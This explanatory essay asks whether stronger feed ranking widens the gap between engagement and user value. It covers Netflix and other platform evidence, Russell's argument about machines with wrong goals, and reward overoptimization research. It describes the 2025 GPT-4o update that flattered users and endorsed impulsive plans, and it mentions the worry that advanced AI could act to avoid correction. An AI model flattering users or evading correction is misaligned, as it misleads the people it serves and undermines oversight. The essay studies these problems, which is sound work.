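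In 2021 and 2022, Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links. The Integrity Institute, an outside group of technology workers, found that 60 to 80 percent of the entries failed basic checks. Some came from anonymous accounts or spam networks, and others were copied or broke Facebook's rules. In 2019, Facebook had found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn high engagement.

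These cases suggest that people gain the most from copying and spam when their posts reach the top. They would support a link with optimization strength only if the top posts got worse as the ranker improved, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether they did. It would also help to know the failure rate among ordinary posts, because a 60 percent failure rate among top posts is alarming only if most ordinary posts pass.

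Milli's audit compared Twitter's 2023 ranking with no ranking and found that ranking lowered value for political posts but not overall. Because it compared only these two feeds, the audit can't show what happens at intermediate or stronger levels of ranking.

### More plays and slightly less approval

Netflix has come closest to testing a stronger ranker against a weaker one. In an experiment on 8.5 million subscribers between February and April 2025, it froze the recommender for some at the start and gave the others every improvement engineers released over the next 60 days. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix during the project, compared the groups.

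| Outcome | Change with the improving recommender |
|---|---|
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes on the first day, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Positive thumbs ratings | +0.57% |

People found more titles they liked enough to keep watching or to rate positively. But the share of plays that received a positive thumb and the share that lasted 30 minutes both fell slightly, and both declines were statistically significant. The shares that lasted 15 or 45 minutes did not change, nor did the ratio of positive to negative thumbs.

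Total value can rise while the average value per title falls. For example, someone who used to play ten titles a month and like six of them might now play eleven and like 6.4. They are better off, but the share they like has dropped from 60 percent to 58. The gap can therefore grow even while value rises. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the recommender persuaded people to try titles at the edge of their interests. They found that people's later choices suited them less well than their first ones, but could not establish whether the extra plays were better or worse matches than the plays they replaced.

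The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better prediction, because Netflix also changed the recommender's goal by adjusting how much weight training gave to plays, viewing time and thumbs. Thumbs were part of what the recommender was learning to produce, so a question that Netflix had never used in training would have been a better test of value.

Kuaishou's test of better watch-time predictions focused more narrowly on one goal. People watched more without liking, sharing or commenting significantly more, which is consistent with a growing gap. But the test lasted only a day, and likes, shares and comments are also forms of engagement.

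We can't infer much from either result about a feed where anyone can post. Netflix has about 7,000 titles in the United States, and companies spend months or years making them, so nobody can quickly add a thousand imitations of a recent hit. Subscribers also pay every month, which gives them a regular reason to consider whether the service is worth having. If stronger ranking harms users mainly by attracting worse material, Netflix is one of the platforms where that harm is least likely to appear.

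### Evidence that can't settle either question

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) used simulation to compare a wider range of recommenders. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million Netflix users, then calculated how engagement would change if Netflix used cruder recommenders.

| Recommender | Engagement (current = 100) |
|---|---|
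| Random | 84 |
| Most popular titles for everyone | 88 |
| Netflix's method of ten years earlier | 96 |
| Current | 100 |

Most of the added engagement came from matching titles to people. In the model, targeting accounted for 41.9 percent of the difference in engagement between people who got a recommendation and an average person who did not. Only 6.8 percent came from the effect that recommending a title has on anybody, and the rest reflected tastes that people already had. In a randomized check, the model predicted well which titles people would switch to when recommendations changed, with a correlation of 0.86.

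Good targeting is evidence against the idea that Netflix gets people to watch whatever it recommends. But it doesn't show whether they were glad they watched, because a title can match someone's impulses as closely as their considered tastes. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit.

Research on shopping comes closer to measuring value, because people spend money. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues at the furniture shop Wayfair. Personalized rankings produced substantially more consumer surplus than a bestseller list, though the gains were uneven. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the price. The experiment is good evidence that a stronger ranker can help people choose furniture.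 But economists estimate surplus from people's choices, which they treat as the measure of value, so the estimate would not reflect any regret buyers felt later.

The metric changes since 2012 don't isolate the effect of stronger ranking either. While YouTube's recommended viewing grew roughly fivefold, the company also moved from clicks to watch time, added surveys, and gained many more users and videos. If viewers had become less satisfied over that period, any of these changes could have been the reason. Platforms also tend to replace a metric after it fails, so a list of replacements leaves out the years in which a metric worked well enough to keep.

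People complained about Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions metric within months of its introduction, when the ranker can't have been much stronger than the one before it. This timing suggests that the choice of metric can matter more than years of better prediction.

According to Stanford University, Epstein's study of X found that an algorithm drifts further from what people care about as it gets smarter. But the study did not compare X's ranker with a smarter or simpler version, so it can't support that claim.

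### Feeds in arguments about advanced AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made feeds a standard example of the danger of giving a machine the wrong goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes a system designed to maximize clicks. It can show people what they like, but it is more effective to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views may be more predictable. The system can change people this way without understanding politics, as long as it has a goal and can influence the people it learns from. Russell argues that a more intelligent machine with a mistaken goal could do far more damage.

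The strength of the evidence differs greatly across three claims. It is well established that rankers exploit poor measures, with examples ranging from clickbait to Facebook's angry reactions. Simulations support the claim that rankers make users more predictable, whether by design or by accident, but no study of a real platform has demonstrated it. Gauthier's experiment on X found changes in opinions and followed accounts, but did not test whether people became easier to predict. For the claim that more capable systems do worse with the same flawed goal, the evidence from feeds is mixed, as described above.

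Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, debated these points with Russell online in October 2019. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks years before, and had since stopped using time spent as its criterion. He argued that engineers would make mistakes with AI, as they had with early cars and aeroplanes, and would correct them. Russell replied that Facebook had changed its goal because the goal was wrong, and that this showed a capable company could give a powerful system the wrong goal.

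Companies that could change their ranking goals did not always do so quickly when the old goal served them. YouTube's leaders took six months to agree to replace clicks as the goal, and Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions.

Still, the difficulty in correcting feeds lay with managers and incentives. A ranker cannot detect that engineers plan to change its weights, and it cannot stop them. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that could foresee a correction and act to avoid it. The history of feeds, including their successful corrections, offers no evidence on whether that will happen.

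Platforms also discovered many of their mistakes because users could recognize a bad result. Someone who clicks on a misleading thumbnail knows within seconds that it was misleading. Users are less able to reveal mistakes when they can't judge the result, as when a viewer gives five stars to a flat-earth video, and they would be even less able to with an AI system whose work is too difficult for them to check.

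*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models an algorithm that maximizes engagement with a user who has conflicting desires, and notes that the same framework covers a language model trained to win human approval. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) varied the strength of optimization directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against an imperfect score that stood in for a better one. As optimization increased, the imperfect score kept rising while the better one rose and then fell. The better score came from another model instead of from people, so the experiment shows how a proxy can fail but not how soon human users would notice.

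### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar failure with real users in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

During training, a model gets a reward for good answers, and OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

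OpenAI tested the new model before release much as platforms test changes to a feed. Small A/B tests suggested that users liked it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model. It later said it had given the positive results too much weight relative to the testers' doubts.

This closely resembles thumbs and stars on a video platform, since people rate something in the moment and a system learns to produce more of what they rate highly. But OpenAI had changed what the model was rewarded for, as Facebook did in 2018. The episode is evidence that adding a poor proxy can do harm quickly, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a more capable model does more harm with the same proxy. OpenAI could reverse the change within days because the flattery was obvious. A model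 that flattered more subtly might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

### An experiment that varies only strength

A large platform could largely determine whether the gap grows as ranking gets stronger by using its existing tools. It would use the same value function for everyone and randomly assign users to five rankers of increasing strength, from random order to its best model. Engineers already train models of several sizes to study how performance improves with size, so the intermediate rankers would take little extra work. They could also weaken the best model by adding random noise to its predictions. All five groups would keep the same rules against illegal and abusive content, but the platform would have to switch off its other quality signals, which would otherwise hide the damage that engagement ranking does on its own.

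Each day, the platform would ask some users about a randomly chosen post they had seen the day before, for instance whether they were glad to have seen it. None of the rankers would be allowed to use the answers. The platform would learn whether ratings rise or fall as ranking gets stronger and, if they rise and then fall, how strong it could make the ranking before they start to fall.

To measure the gap, the platform also needs a second set of five groups, whose rankers have the same strengths but select on predicted ratings. The difference in ratings between two groups at the same strength is how much users lose because the platform ranks by engagement. If that difference increases from the weakest pair to the strongest, the gap is growing, even if ratings rise in both sets.

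The platform would need 39,200 answers from different people in each group, or 392,000 for all ten, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between two groups. It would want several times that many so that it could look separately at politics, health and the posts with the highest predicted engagement, where a fall is most likely.

The groups should stay in place for at least a year, because habits and tastes change slowly. Even then, the experiment would not show how creators respond to different rankers, since all ten groups would draw on the same pool of posts. A platform could measure that response by giving whole countries different rankers, but it would have far fewer units to compare and would need to choose countries whose creators mostly make videos for their own market.
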